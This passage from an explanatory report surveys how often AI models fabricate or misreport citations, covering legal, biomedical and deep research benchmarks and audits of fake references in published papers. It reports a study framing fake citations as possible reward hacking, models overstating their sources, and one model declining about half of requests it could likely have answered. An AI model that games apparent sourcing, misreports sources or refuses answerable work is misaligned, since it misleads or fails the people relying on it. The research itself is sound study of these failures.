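| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 21.8% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | 59.5% |
| Grok 4 Fast | September 2025 | 80.0% |
| Hunyuan-A13B | June 2025 | 94.9% |

GPT-5's rate is almost eight times the rate for GPT-5.1 in the legal experiment. The two models are closely related, so most of the gap probably comes from the task. A model drafting a legal objection can choose the relevant cases it can cite most reliably, but one that has to list 30 papers on digital libraries soon runs out of papers it can cite reliably.

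An even narrower task is to supply one missing reference. Maxim Topaz, who led the audit of published biomedical papers, tested this with largely the same team in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (Topaz, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). They took 69 passages from biomedical papers, removed a reference from each and asked the models to fill the gap. The models came out between March 2023 and May 2026, and none had web search. The models invented a paper in 55.4% of their 24,518 responses. For the five models released in 2026, the figure was 35.3%.

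The test was harsh because in 50 of the 69 passages, the reference the researchers removed was itself a published fabrication, so there may have been no real paper that fit. The models rarely reproduced the published fabrication and usually made up a different one.

The results depended heavily on model size. Ministral 3B, a very small model, invented 98.4% of its references and produced none that the researchers could verify. For every developer with models of several sizes in the test, the smallest model produced the fewest verifiable references. An average across models is therefore a poor guide to how the model a particular person is using will perform.

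Even when a model named a real paper and gave a working identifier, it often got the authors wrong. The journal was right 97.1% of the time and the year 95.8%, but the full author list only 51.7%. Typically the model had the right first author and made up the others, which is only a bibliographic error but a stranger one than the misprints scholars make. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 found real papers about equally often, in 77.6% and 76.6% of responses. Among those papers, Opus 4.6 named the authors correctly 78.7% of the time and Sonnet 4.5 only 28.7%.

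### The newest models

A legal test covers the models current in late 2026, but tests of scholarly references do not yet. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) gave 33 models 500 questions based on Thai court decisions. The models had to name the statute sections that applied, and the researchers checked whether each section existed. The table gives results from November 2026 for models answering from memory.

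| Model | Sections checked | Nonexistent |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 6,157 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4,940 | 1 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 3,692 | 1 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 3,995 | 3 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 4,489 | 4 |

GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 invented 0.2% of the sections they cited. Small models were still unreliable, and the worst of them, Nemotron 3 Nano Omni, invented 53.0%.

By this measure, the best models now fabricate references so rarely that a person could hardly do better. Claude Fable 5.1 fabricated none of its 6,157 citations, so its true rate on such questions is probably below one in 2,000.

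Statutes are an easy case, however, and these models may not be as reliable with journal articles. Statute sections run in numbered order, so a model that gets the name of a long code right can often cite a real section by guessing the number, whereas a guessed title and author list almost never match a real paper. A real section can also be the wrong one. Even with a search tool, only 36% to 61% of the sections that the commercial models cited were ones the court had relied on, though the extra sections often came from the same act.

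### Web addresses from models that can search

Rao and colleagues studied models that search the web before answering, including two deep research agents. Their main comparison used existing answers to 100 research questions in English and Chinese. In those answers, ten models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had cited about 23,000 web addresses, and the researchers tested whether each address worked.

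When an address failed, they looked for it in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. A copy there showed that the page had existed and the link had since stopped working. If there was no copy, they classed the address as hallucinated. They call their estimates conservative, but this method can also overcount, because a real page that the archive never saved will be classed as hallucinated once it goes offline.

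| System | Addresses per question | No sign they existed | Dead links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 6 | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| OpenAI deep research | 41 | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 16 | 4.8% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4o with search | 4 | 8.8% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 113 | 13.3% | 5.2% |

Rao and colleagues report that the deep research agents fabricated more than the ordinary search models, 10.7% against 4.8%. That comparison is misleading because the agents' high average is mostly due to Google's Gemini, which supplied nearly three quarters of their addresses. OpenAI's agent had a lower rate than six of the eight search models, and the other two, both Claude models, did slightly better.

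The mix of dead and invented addresses can hint at whether a model retrieved the pages it cited. A model that retrieves pages will sometimes pick up a link that has since died. Four OpenAI search models had no dead links, because none of their failed addresses had an archived copy. Rao and colleagues think these models may have written some addresses from memory instead of copying them from search results, though each model cited only about 300 to 400 addresses.

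A larger collection of 168,021 web addresses covered 32 fields and three newer models. Of these addresses, 8.2% failed, ranging from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology. The addresses came from the search tools' records, which can include pages that the answer never cited, so the figures are better evidence about stale search results than about fabrication.

Rao and colleagues gave three models a small program that tests a web address and looks it up in the archive, so that the models could check their own links and replace the bad ones. On 435 questions, the share of failing addresses fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

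Those final rates leave out the 10% to 20% of addresses that the program couldn't classify, mostly because websites blocked it. When the researchers opened a sample of such addresses from the earlier answers in a real browser, 11% were dead. If the rate is the same here, roughly another 2% of the corrected links don't work. GPT-5 nano, a much smaller model using the same program, kept proposing addresses that the program had already flagged, and 7.5% of its final links failed.

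### Having the source at hand

Every model in that study could search, so the study can't show how much search helps. The best evidence comes from comparing the same model across studies. In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026), eleven models cited papers from a list in the prompt. At most 1.2% of any model's citations matched nothing on the list, and for five models every citation matched. The table shows how much Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate varied by task.

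| What Gemini 2.5 Pro was working from | What counted as fabricated | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Memory (*GhostCite*) | A title with no close match | 59.7% |
| Web search (Rao and colleagues) | A failed address with no archived copy | 4.8% |
| A supplied list (*When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*) | A citation to nothing on the list | 0.0% |

The three measures differ, but not by nearly enough to explain a drop from 60% to zero.

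One result in *GhostCite* seems to contradict this. With online search and step-by-step reasoning switched on, its models' average fabrication rate rose slightly, from 52.7% to 54.8%, and GPT-5's rose from 42.5% to 59.0%. But the researchers controlled these settings through another company's service, and models don't always use search when it is available. When Akarajaradwong and colleagues made a search tool available, all 13 commercial models invented almost no statute sections, while several small models that rarely or never used the tool still invented up to 23.8%.

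A chatbot can get a citation wrong even when the user supplies the source. *Bye-bye, Bluebook?* (Dahl and Martínez, 2026) describes a lawyer at Latham & Watkins who gave a chatbot the correct title, year and link for a source and asked it only to format the citation. The chatbot's citation gave the wrong title and authors, and she filed it in court.

### Obscure subjects

Models cite famous works much more accurately than obscure ones. In *GhostCite*, the average fabrication rate ranged from 28.8% for research on language processing to 80.2% for digital libraries. It also rose with the publication year given in the reference, from 27.6% for 2000 to 98.8% for 2025. The 2025 rate was so high because the models' training data included few or no papers from that year.

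An experiment with GPT-4o found the same pattern within one field. Naddaf and Quill report that the model wrote six literature reviews on three mental disorders and made up nearly 20% of the 176 references. According to Rao and colleagues, the rate was 6% for major depression but 28% to 29% for two disorders that researchers have studied less, binge eating disorder and body dysmorphic disorder.

Fabricated references can be very convincing. One listed a nonexistent 2022 article on single-session therapy in the *Annual Review of Clinical Psychology* and credited it to three psychologists who had published together. The volume and page numbers were plausible for that year, and the identifier began the way the journal's identifiers do.

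In *GhostCite*, GPT-5 was more likely to repeat real references than fabricated ones when asked again. About half of the real references it gave were titles it had already produced, compared with 4% of the fabricated ones.

### Asking for references, and for more of them

Asking a model for citations can make it fabricate them. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) asked twelve models, ranging in size from 8 to 70 billion parameters, 900 questions on law, science and medicine. Nine of the models had undergone post-training, which turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. When the prompt asked for at least two citations, the share of these assistants' answers with a fabricated or misused citation rose from 34.2% to 73.7%. In the three raw models, the share fell from 9.0% to 0.8%, but they seldom cited anything.

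Asking for a long answer without mentioning sources had a much smaller effect, so length alone wasn't the cause. Naboulsi suggests that training may reward answers that look well sourced, but accepts that the models may just have been following instructions. The answers also contained more citations, which accounts for part of the increase.

Asking for a longer list doesn't seem to make each reference less reliable. *GhostCite* found no consistent difference in fabrication rates between requests for 10, 20 and 30 references. A longer list still contains more fakes, so at a rate of 50%, a request for 30 references yields about 15 fakes, compared with about five for a request for 10.

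### Freedom to decline

Letting a model say it doesn't know gives it an alternative to inventing a reference. When Naboulsi told the models that admitting uncertainty was better than guessing, the share of answers with any citation fell from 67.7% to 31.9%. Few commercial models decline unprompted. In the biomedical test, only Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so more than 3% of the time.

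Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate of the 26 models, 10.2%, but it declined 52.1% of the requests. Of the references it supplied, 21.3% were fabricated. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely declined, and it fabricated 13.0% of its references. Topaz and colleagues warn that refusals affect how a fabrication rate should be interpreted.

Out of 100 requests, Opus 4.8 named a real paper about 38 times, while Sonnet 4.5 gave a real paper with a working identifier about 77 times and produced only about three more fakes. The older Opus 4.6 found a verifiable paper 78 times in 100, so Opus 4.8 probably refused many requests it could have answered correctly.

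## How often AI answers misreport real sources

AI models can misreport real sources, and models that search the web now do this far more often than they invent sources. AI legal research tools from 2024 answered 17% to 33% of test questions with a false statement or a false citation. In deep research reports by leading models from 2026, AI judges found no support on the cited page for 23% to 61% of cited claims. The 2026 figures are probably too high, because AI judges reject many sound citations.

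### Commercial legal research tools

In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested three products that retrieve legal documents before answering: Lexis+ AI from LexisNexis, and Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI from Thomson Reuters. LexisNexis was advertising its linked citations as "hallucination-free", which was true in the narrow sense that the links led to real documents.

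The researchers asked each product 202 questions. Eighty were general questions of law, and 70 had answers that depended on the date or the court. Another 30 were about simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 had a false premise. One of these was a request for a case showing that a pedestrian commits theft by absorbing sunlight that would otherwise have reached someone's solar panels. The researchers registered the questions in advance, so they couldn't pick the ones that the products got wrong.

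Magesh and colleagues scored every answer by hand. They called an answer incorrect if it contained any false information, and misgrounded if it was correct but its source didn't support it. For example, a misgrounded answer might rightly say that the Constitution protects same-sex marriage but cite *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning. Misgrounded answers are the closest match to human quotation errors, but the headline hallucination rates combine them with incorrect answers, many of which also misreported a case.

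Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on just over one question in six, and Westlaw's tool on one in three. Ask Practical Law AI's rate was that low only because 62% of its answers were incomplete, meaning that it refused, didn't address the question or gave no citation. About half of its complete answers contained a hallucination, compared with about 44% for Westlaw and 21% for Lexis+ AI.

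Westlaw's tool also wrote longer answers, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, which probably explains part of the gap. Dividing each product's rate by its average answer length leaves Westlaw about 20% worse than Lexis+ AI, rather than nearly twice as bad. The adjustment is crude because an answer with three errors counts the same as an answer with one.

The human scoring was fairly consistent. A fourth rater, who hadn't discussed the task with the other three, rescored 48 answers and agreed with 85.4% of the original labels. The kappa was 0.77, close to the average of 0.73 in the medical studies of human quotation errors.

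Many of the errors would count as major by the medical standard. Westlaw's tool cited *Robers v. United States* for the opposite of what the Supreme Court decided. Another of its answers credited a court with recognising players' rights to their digital property in the online world Second Life, when the court was only describing an announcement by the company being sued. The tool also stated that the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed a US Supreme Court decision, although state courts have no power to do so.

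Reasoning errors contributed to 61% of Westlaw's hallucinated answers, often when the tool had retrieved relevant documents. The most common cause for Lexis+ AI was failing to find the right documents, which contributed to 47% of its hallucinated answers. Better search would therefore help Lexis+ AI more than Westlaw.

These results describe products from March to May 2024, and the questions were deliberately hard. Magesh and colleagues say they weren't trying to estimate how often lawyers get a hallucinated answer in practice. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) still gives 17% to 33% as the rate at which legal research systems with retrieval hallucinate. The study shows that retrieval hadn't eliminated hallucinations in 2024, but it doesn't measure how reliable the current products are.

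### Medical and scientific answers

Researchers outside law have also found that a citation to a real source can still be inaccurate. According to *When fluency outpaces provenance*, the SourceCheckup project tested whether the sources cited in AI answers supported their medical statements and found that working links didn't guarantee full support, even for models with retrieval.

In *Accuracy Is Not Enough*, GPT-5 scored higher than the average senior resident on a postgraduate orthopaedic exam, but one third of its references were fabricated or misrepresented. This happened with correct answers as well as wrong ones, so a doctor couldn't assume that a correct answer had sound references. The share of references that misreported a real paper must be lower than one third, because that figure includes fabrications.

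*Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (2026) separates the two problems better. Seven research agents each had five attempts to find up to 20 papers, all published before 2005, on how calcium binds to a protein in heart muscle, and to extract measurements and experimental details from them. Five of the agents, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, cited only real papers.

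The data the agents reported was much less reliable. Averaged over seven items, such as species and temperature, Opus 4.8's data matched the correct values only 39.9% of the time, and GPT-5.5's only 37.1%. No agent exceeded 60% on any item. Some of these failures are probably missing values, since even the best agent missed about half of the papers experts had chosen. The results therefore don't show that the agents misreported 60% of what they read. Still, both agents would have received a perfect score if only their reference lists had been checked.

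### Citation support in deep research reports

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, gave 14 models questions from a set of 130 and had them write research reports with links to web pages. Software paired each sentence with each page it cited, and an AI judge decided whether the page supported the facts in the sentence. The researchers calibrated this judge by reviewing 50 to 100 of its decisions themselves. For seven of the models, the table shows the share of pairs that passed each test.

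| Model | Link works | Page is on the right topic | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

Links in these reports nearly always lead to a real page, usually on the right subject, which makes the unsupported claims easy to miss. Newer models weren't reliably better. Opus 4.6 did worse than Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 did worse than GPT-5.2.

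More searching seemed to make models misreport sources more often. Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls, such as searches, from 2 to 150. The share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Opus 4.6, while the links stayed sound. The researchers think the models had more information than they could combine accurately. However, they tested only two models this way, and part of the fall could come from how they scored the reports.

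Their software checked each cited page separately. If a sentence combines facts from two pages, both citations can fail because neither page alone supports the whole sentence. Reports based on more searches may well contain more sentences like this. The software also applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, even those the model was not attributing to that source. Both choices would make the models look less accurate than they were.

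The AI judge is another source of error. In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, a later study from the same group at the accounting firm PwC, Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) measured how often such judges are wrong. They deliberately introduced errors into about 60% of the sourced claims in a long report. One claim was changed to say that a Taylor series is a finite sum, although the cited textbook says it is infinite. Six AI models labelled the 624 pairs of claims and citations, and a human reviewer checked every label. Eight AI judges then tried to match the final labels.

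The judges rejected about 86% of claims with even the subtlest kinds of alteration. But they also rejected between 18% and 47% of the citations that did support their claims, depending on the judge. The strictest judge would give a report with perfect citations a score of 53%, about what Opus 4.6 received from Onweller and colleagues.

These error rates may not apply to ordinary reports, since the researchers designed this one to be difficult and only 18.4% of its pairs were sound. But the rates are large enough to make the support scores more useful for comparing models than for estimating how often any one model misreports its sources.

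### Missing citations and misreported sources

A model may give an unsupported citation without having misread anything. It may have found the claim on one page and cited another, or cited nothing. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) traced such errors through three open-source deep research systems. In each system, some agents search and summarise web pages, others write notes from the summaries, and an orchestrator assembles the final report.

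In Nvidia's AI-Q system, 84.7% of the errors in final reports began with the orchestrator. Only about 31% of the orchestrator's errors were claims that its inputs didn't fully support. In the rest, the information was in the inputs, but the orchestrator had left out some or all of the citations or had relied on notes that had none. Those errors make claims harder to check, but they are less serious than crediting a source with something it doesn't say.

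The systems made far fewer mistakes when they worked on one document at a time. Hirsch and colleagues sampled roughly 100 to 200 sentences from most types of agent, using 20 research questions. When agents summarised a single page, 0.9% of sentences had a mistake in one system and 14.9% in another, which ran on a smaller model. When AI-Q's search agent summarised all the pages from a search together, 62.0% of its sentences had a mistake. These counts include missing citations as well as false claims. GPT-5 mini judged the sentences, and it gave the same label as human annotators for 76% of 50 sentences.

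Ordinary chat assistants also leave out many citations. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) checked claims in answers from assistants including ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. The attached citations supported 30% to 46% of claims, depending on the assistant and the setting. Pages the assistant had found but not cited supported another 14% to 53%. At least 15% to 20% of claims had no support in any of the pages, and these were less likely to be true.

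### Conclusions stronger than the evidence

Even when sources support every sentence in a report, the report can overstate what those sources show as a whole. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) call this "smoothing" in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*. Their tests include newer models than those used in the studies of individual citations.

Singha Roy and colleagues used AI models to extract the main conclusions from each report and then search every document the report cited. One agent looked for evidence that supported a conclusion, and another looked for evidence that limited or contradicted it. An AI judge compared the conclusion with all the evidence and scored it from 1 (no overstatement) to 5. They treat a score of 3 or more as materially misleading and a score of 4 or 5 as severe. The table gives results for one of their four sets of questions, with 430 to 445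 conclusions per system.

| System | Conclusions materially overstated | Severely overstated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.4% | 2.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 28.9% | 3.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 51.5% | 3.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.5% | 6.2% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 93.4% | 35.3% |

One report stated that a technique for training AI across several institutions "fundamentally resolves" the problem of differences in their data while "strictly preserving" privacy. The sources showed only that the technique helped. It still performed worse as the differences grew, and attacks on privacy were still possible.

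Judging whether a conclusion is too strong is harder than checking a number, and the human raters often disagreed. Two people who scored the same 73 conclusions gave identical scores for 58% of them and scores within one point for 96%. One of these raters agreed with the AI judge on about 62% of the conclusions it had rated as materially overstated. The judge gave that rating to 51.5% of Opus 5.5's conclusions. If the same proportion held there, the rater would confirm a material overstatement in about 32% of them, plus any that the judge had missed.

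The models overstate their sources partly because they hardly read them. GPT-5.6 Luna opened only 19% of the pages it cited and Sonnet 5 only 2%. In about two thirds of their reports, they opened none of the cited pages. Luna relied almost entirely on excerpts from search results (median length 585 characters), which often leave out qualifications further down the page. Many researchers who miscited Stang's commentary probably didn't read past its title either.

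When the researchers made the models read the full documents and told them to match the strength of each claim to the evidence, the share of materially overstated conclusions fell from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet 5. Either change alone had a much smaller effect. The improved reports were longer than the originals, so the models hadn't simply avoided errors by writing less.

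This experiment also qualifies the finding that more searching reduces accuracy. Extra search results may make a model less accurate, but giving it the full text of the sources it has already chosen seems to help.

### Altered quotations

A false quotation is easier to prove than an overstated conclusion, because a reader can check whether the words appear in the source. It can also be more misleading, since readers expect quoted words to be exact. UNC Law Library reports that in the 2026 case *D'Ambrosio v. Meta Platforms*, the federal appeals court in Chicago discussed a lawyer's misuse of generative AI that included a false quotation from a real decision.

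Legal databases are beginning to treat misreporting a real source as a separate kind of error. According to UNC Law Library, Lexis plans to mark suspected AI inventions in court opinions and explain what is wrong with each. Its categories include a nonexistent case, a false quotation from a real case and a false account of what a real case decided. This should make it easier to count the misquotations that courts have noticed, but not the ones they missed.

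The rate at which AI models misquote is much harder to estimate. Rao and colleagues tested whether the web addresses in AI answers worked, and they list quoted text that doesn't appear on the cited page as a separate failure that needs its own study. The rate of unsupported claims is a poor substitute, because a misquotation can still convey the source's meaning and an accurate quotation can distort it.

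Copying a source's exact words prevents misquotation but not distortion. Two of the systems that Hirsch and colleagues studied pass exact excerpts from web pages between agents. The judge found that the full document didn't support 3.8% of the excerpts in one system and 6.4% in the other as they stood, because the system had cut necessary context.

### Overruled cases

The closest legal equivalent of citing a retracted paper is relying on an overruled case. Searching a current database doesn't necessarily prevent this, because the old decision is still in it and may closely match the question.

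In the tests by Magesh and colleagues, Lexis+ AI explained when police may search a car for a driver's identity documents, using a rule from a case called *Arturo D.* It cited *People v. Lopez* in support, but *Lopez* overturned that rule. Another tool, Ask Practical Law AI, stated that courts still judge abortion restrictions by the "undue burden" standard, which the Supreme Court abandoned in 2022. All three articles it cited discuss that change, and one mentions the overturning of *Roe v. Wade* in its title.

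Magesh and colleagues found that inapplicable authority contributed to 38% of the hallucinated answers from Lexis+ AI, 34% of those from Ask Practical Law AI and 23% of those from Westlaw. This category includes overruled cases as well as cases from the wrong court or about the wrong statute.

Westlaw's tool sometimes repeated a point from an overruled case without citing anything. Magesh and colleagues suspect that it wrote its answer first and added citations afterwards, leaving out any case that Westlaw's warning system had flagged. If so, the tool kept the outdated claim but omitted the citation that would have let a lawyer discover the problem.

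## Fabricated references in published papers and court filings

Some AI models working from memory invent more than half of the references they supply, but only a small share of references in published papers are fabricated. Estimates for the second half of 2025 run from about one in 8,000 references in medical papers to one in 50 in a collection of social science preprints. Most references in these papers probably never came from a model, so the low rates don't show that authors catch most of what AI models invent. By November 2026 a researcher in Paris had collected 2,334 court cases involving material invented by AI, but nobody knows what share of filings contain such material.

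### Checking references by their identifiers

In an audit published in *The Lancet* in May 2026, Topaz and colleagues examined papers from January 2023 to mid-February 2026 in the open-access part of PubMed Central, an archive of full-text medical papers. According to Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026), the papers contained 125.6 million references. The researchers checked the 97.1 million that had a PubMed identifier, a number linking the reference to a PubMed record.

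According to CIDRAP, software fetched the record for each identifier and compared it with the details printed in the paper. Filters then removed mismatches that were likely false alarms, such as informally shortened titles. The researchers searched for the remaining titles in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. They classed a reference as an error if the work existed under a different identifier, and as fabricated if no database had it.

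In 2023, one paper in 2,828 contained at least one fabricated reference. The share rose to one in 458 during 2025 and one in 277 in the first weeks of 2026. Review articles had 16.7 fabricated references per 10,000 papers, and other papers had 10.6. Some of the fabricated references have already spread to other articles and to systematic reviews that inform clinical care, according to a press release from the University of Eastern Finland, where one of the researchers works.

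The system flagged 4,046 references as fabricated, but its precision was 91%, so roughly 360 of them were probably real works. The researchers didn't measure recall, so the number of fabricated references the system missed is unknown.

### Subtracting the rate from before chatbots

Zhao and colleagues also covered about 2.5 million papers, which came from three preprint collections and a 10% random sample of PubMed Central.

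The researchers first searched for each reference's title in two large databases and found matches for 95.1%. An AI model then removed entries that were probably not academic works, such as news articles, leaving 2.33% unmatched. Extracting the titles again more carefully reduced this to 1.54%. Finally, they searched Google Scholar and accepted a reference if they found a matching record or several papers citing the same title.

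The share of references still unmatched was fairly stable until late 2022, and Zhao and colleagues subtracted that earlier share as the background rate. In simplified form, their estimate of the number of fabricated references is N(u − b), where N is the number of references, u is the current unmatched share and b is the background share.

| Collection | Main subjects | Fabricated share, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
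|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Physics, mathematics, computing | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | Biology | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | Social sciences, law, humanities | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | Medicine and biology | 0.27% | 8,140 |

Their headline figure of 146,932 fabricated references in 2025 is partly a projection, because the data stop in August and the researchers assumed the trends continued until December. Nearly two thirds of the August total comes from PubMed Central, where they sampled one paper in ten and scaled up the count.

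Subtracting a background rate cancels out the software's mistakes if it misreads the same share of references every year. The estimate goes wrong only if the background rate changes, for example because authors have started citing more obscure or very recent work. A rise of just 0.1 percentage points in the background rate would account for more than a third of the PubMed Central estimate.

AI still seems to be the main cause of the increase. Fields on arXiv with stronger signs of AI-assisted writing had more unmatched references, and so did individual papers with those signs. Zhao and colleagues consider their estimate a lower bound, partly because they checked only titles, so a real title with invented authors counts as a match.

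### Why the two totals differ so much

Topaz and colleagues found 4,046 fabricated references in just over three years, while Zhao and colleagues estimated 146,932 in a single year, so the gap between their annual figures is even larger than the totals suggest. Including preprints explains only part of this gap, because the two studies also disagree about PubMed Central.

In the last quarter of 2025, Topaz and colleagues found 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers. They checked about 39 references per paper, so the rate was about 0.013% of references. Zhao and colleagues found a rate of 0.27% for the same archive a few months earlier, about 20 times as high.

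The most likely reason is that the *Lancet* audit only included references with a PubMed identifier. An invented paper has no identifier, so a reference to one could enter the audit only if it carried a false identifier or another paper's. The audit excluded 28.5 million references without identifiers, and fabrications should be more common among these. A fabrication rate of about 1.1% among such references in late 2025 would by itself account for the gap.

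The *Lancet* audit also used very strict filters, which probably missed many fabricated references. Such references were so rare in its data that, to reach 91% precision, it could wrongly flag only about one real reference in 270,000.

The *Lancet* figure is therefore best read as a minimum for medicine. Zhao and colleagues' figure is probably closer to the total, but it depends on a background rate that nobody can observe after 2022. Denny and colleagues say both methods give only broad estimates unless someone carefully checks the references by hand.

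### Why 2023 is not a human baseline

The *Lancet* audit begins in January 2023, when ChatGPT was already available, so that year's rate may not reflect human error alone. Zhao and colleagues found that the unmatched share began rising sharply in 2023. Medical papers typically take 100 to 200 days from submission to publication, so papers written with ChatGPT could have started appearing between March and June.

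In both studies, the steepest rise began later, in mid-2024. Topaz and colleagues attribute the timing partly to the publication delay, but that delay is too short to explain it if counted from ChatGPT's release. They also mention paper mills and changes in which journals the archive includes, according to The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn*. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI search and research assistants, which arrived later, may have encouraged authors to get references from AI.

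The 2023 figures can still give a rough upper limit on human fabrication among the references the audit could check. That year's rate was about four fabricated references per 10,000 papers, or one in 100,000 references, which would be very low even if people had invented all of them.

The true human rate is probably even lower. If the audit's false alarms occurred evenly over time, there were about 1.5 per 10,000 papers each year, which would be more than a third of the fabricated references reported for 2023. However, the ceiling doesn't apply to references without identifiers, where references invented by people could also have gone unnoticed.

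### Conference papers checked by hand

*HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026), a smaller audit, covered 17,842 papers from three leading language technology conferences (ACL, NAACL and EMNLP) and their workshops. It combined software with a manual check of every suspicious paper.

They extracted about 740,000 citations and selected those that mentioned arXiv or one of these conferences. If no title in their databases was at least 90% similar to the cited one, they looked for the work themselves. They counted a citation as fabricated if they couldn't find the work, or if they found a similar one but the citation got at least two important details wrong, such as the authors and the venue. This definition probably includes some badly garbled references to real papers.

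Twenty papers from 2024 (0.28%) had at least one fabricated reference. In 2025 there were 275 (2.59%), and the rate reached 3.7% at EMNLP, the last of that year's conferences. These are minimum figures, because many citations were never checked. The researchers also stopped checking a paper after finding one fake, so their results can't be converted into a rate per reference.

The 2025 rate is about 12 times the share of medical papers affected in the *Lancet* audit that year. Language researchers may use AI more, but the gap also reflects different methods, since Sakai and colleagues didn't require an identifier. Denny and colleagues found a similar level at the main computing education conference, where they confirmed three fabricated references in 2025 and 17 in 2026. The 17 appeared in 2.3% of the 2026 papers.

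### What moderators and reviewers let through

All of these papers had passed some kind of screening, though arXiv's moderators don't systematically check references. Zhao and colleagues obtained data on 30,981 manuscripts the moderators had rejected. By August 2025, about 2.2% of the references in rejected manuscripts were fabricated, a much higher rate than in accepted ones. Even so, the researchers estimate that 78.8% of fabricated references were in manuscripts the moderators accepted.

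Journals also removed few fabricated references before publication. Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to their published versions and estimated that 85.3% of the fabricated references remained. Journals in the top tenth by scientific impact had fewer fabrications, and those in the bottom tenth had more. Among the rest, rates varied from 0.11% to 0.24% with no clear link to impact.

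Fake references can also become harder to detect once authors copy them. Google Scholar creates entries for works that it finds only in other papers' reference lists, and Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of entries that match no real publication. Their method accepts a title that several papers cite, so it would presumably have accepted the phantom Van der Geer article, which hundreds of papers cited.

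### How a rate of 17% became 0.14%

An audit that counts every failed lookup as a fake can overstate fabrication by a factor of more than 100. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors* (İlter, 2026) corrects an audit that İlter posted in January, which covered 50 surveys of research on language models. The first version reported that 17.0% of the citations led to no digital object and attributed this to widespread AI fabrication. İlter redid the work after a reader asked how that figure fitted the paper's own breakdown of failures.

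The original audit extracted references from PDF files, which often loses the spaces between words, so the software sometimes joined an identifier to the text after it. It would look up an identifier ending in "URLhttps", find nothing and record a hallucination. Of 154 supposedly broken identifiers, 116 had extra text attached and 33 were cut short.

The software also extracted no citations from 16 of the 50 papers, and those 16 contained a third of all the references. In other papers it seems to have counted pieces of tables and captions as citations.

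İlter traced all 939 citations that the first audit had called phantoms and found that none was a fabricated reference. Of these, 731 matched a reference in the authors' source files, and an automatic check confirmed 652 as the works the authors had meant to cite. The other 208 matched no reference.

For the new audit, İlter read the reference lists from the papers' source files, which avoids the PDF problem. The lists contained 9,012 checkable scholarly references. Software verified 8,645 and found another 41 to be real works with faulty identifiers. İlter reviewed the remaining 326 with help from an AI model and judged 13 to be fabricated, or 0.14% of the 9,012 (95% confidence interval 0.08% to 0.25%). Nine of the 13 were in papers that the first audit had failed to read.

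Most of the real fabrications mixed invented details with details from genuine works. One reference gave the correct arXiv number for the 2023 paper Self-Refine, but listed invented authors and added "with GPT-4" to the title. Looking up the number would have seemed to confirm the reference. Another reference gave its author as "The AI Guy", which a human reader might have questioned.

The new rate is much more credible, but 11 of the 13 fake references came from just two papers, so another set of 50 surveys could easily give a different rate. The confidence interval doesn't account for this clustering. İlter's rate is lower than the 0.39% that Zhao and colleagues estimated for arXiv, but it is too uncertain to show that their estimate is too high. No one else independently checked İlter's verdicts.

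### Why most flagged references are real

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when fabricated references are rare. Suppose a tool catches 95% of fabricated references and wrongly flags 1% of real ones. At İlter's rate, 100,000 references would include 140 fakes. The tool would catch 133 of them but also flag 999 of the 99,860 real references, so only about 12% of its 1,132 flags would be correct.

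More generally, if p is the share of references that are fabricated, r is the detector's recall and f is its false alarm rate, the share of flagged references that are fabricated is rp / [rp + f(1 − p)]. The table shows how much this share depends on p.

| Share of references fabricated | Where the figure comes from | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.004% | *Lancet* audit, whole period | 0.4% |
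| 0.14% | İlter's corrected audit | 12% |
| 1.91% | SSRN, August 2025 | 65% |
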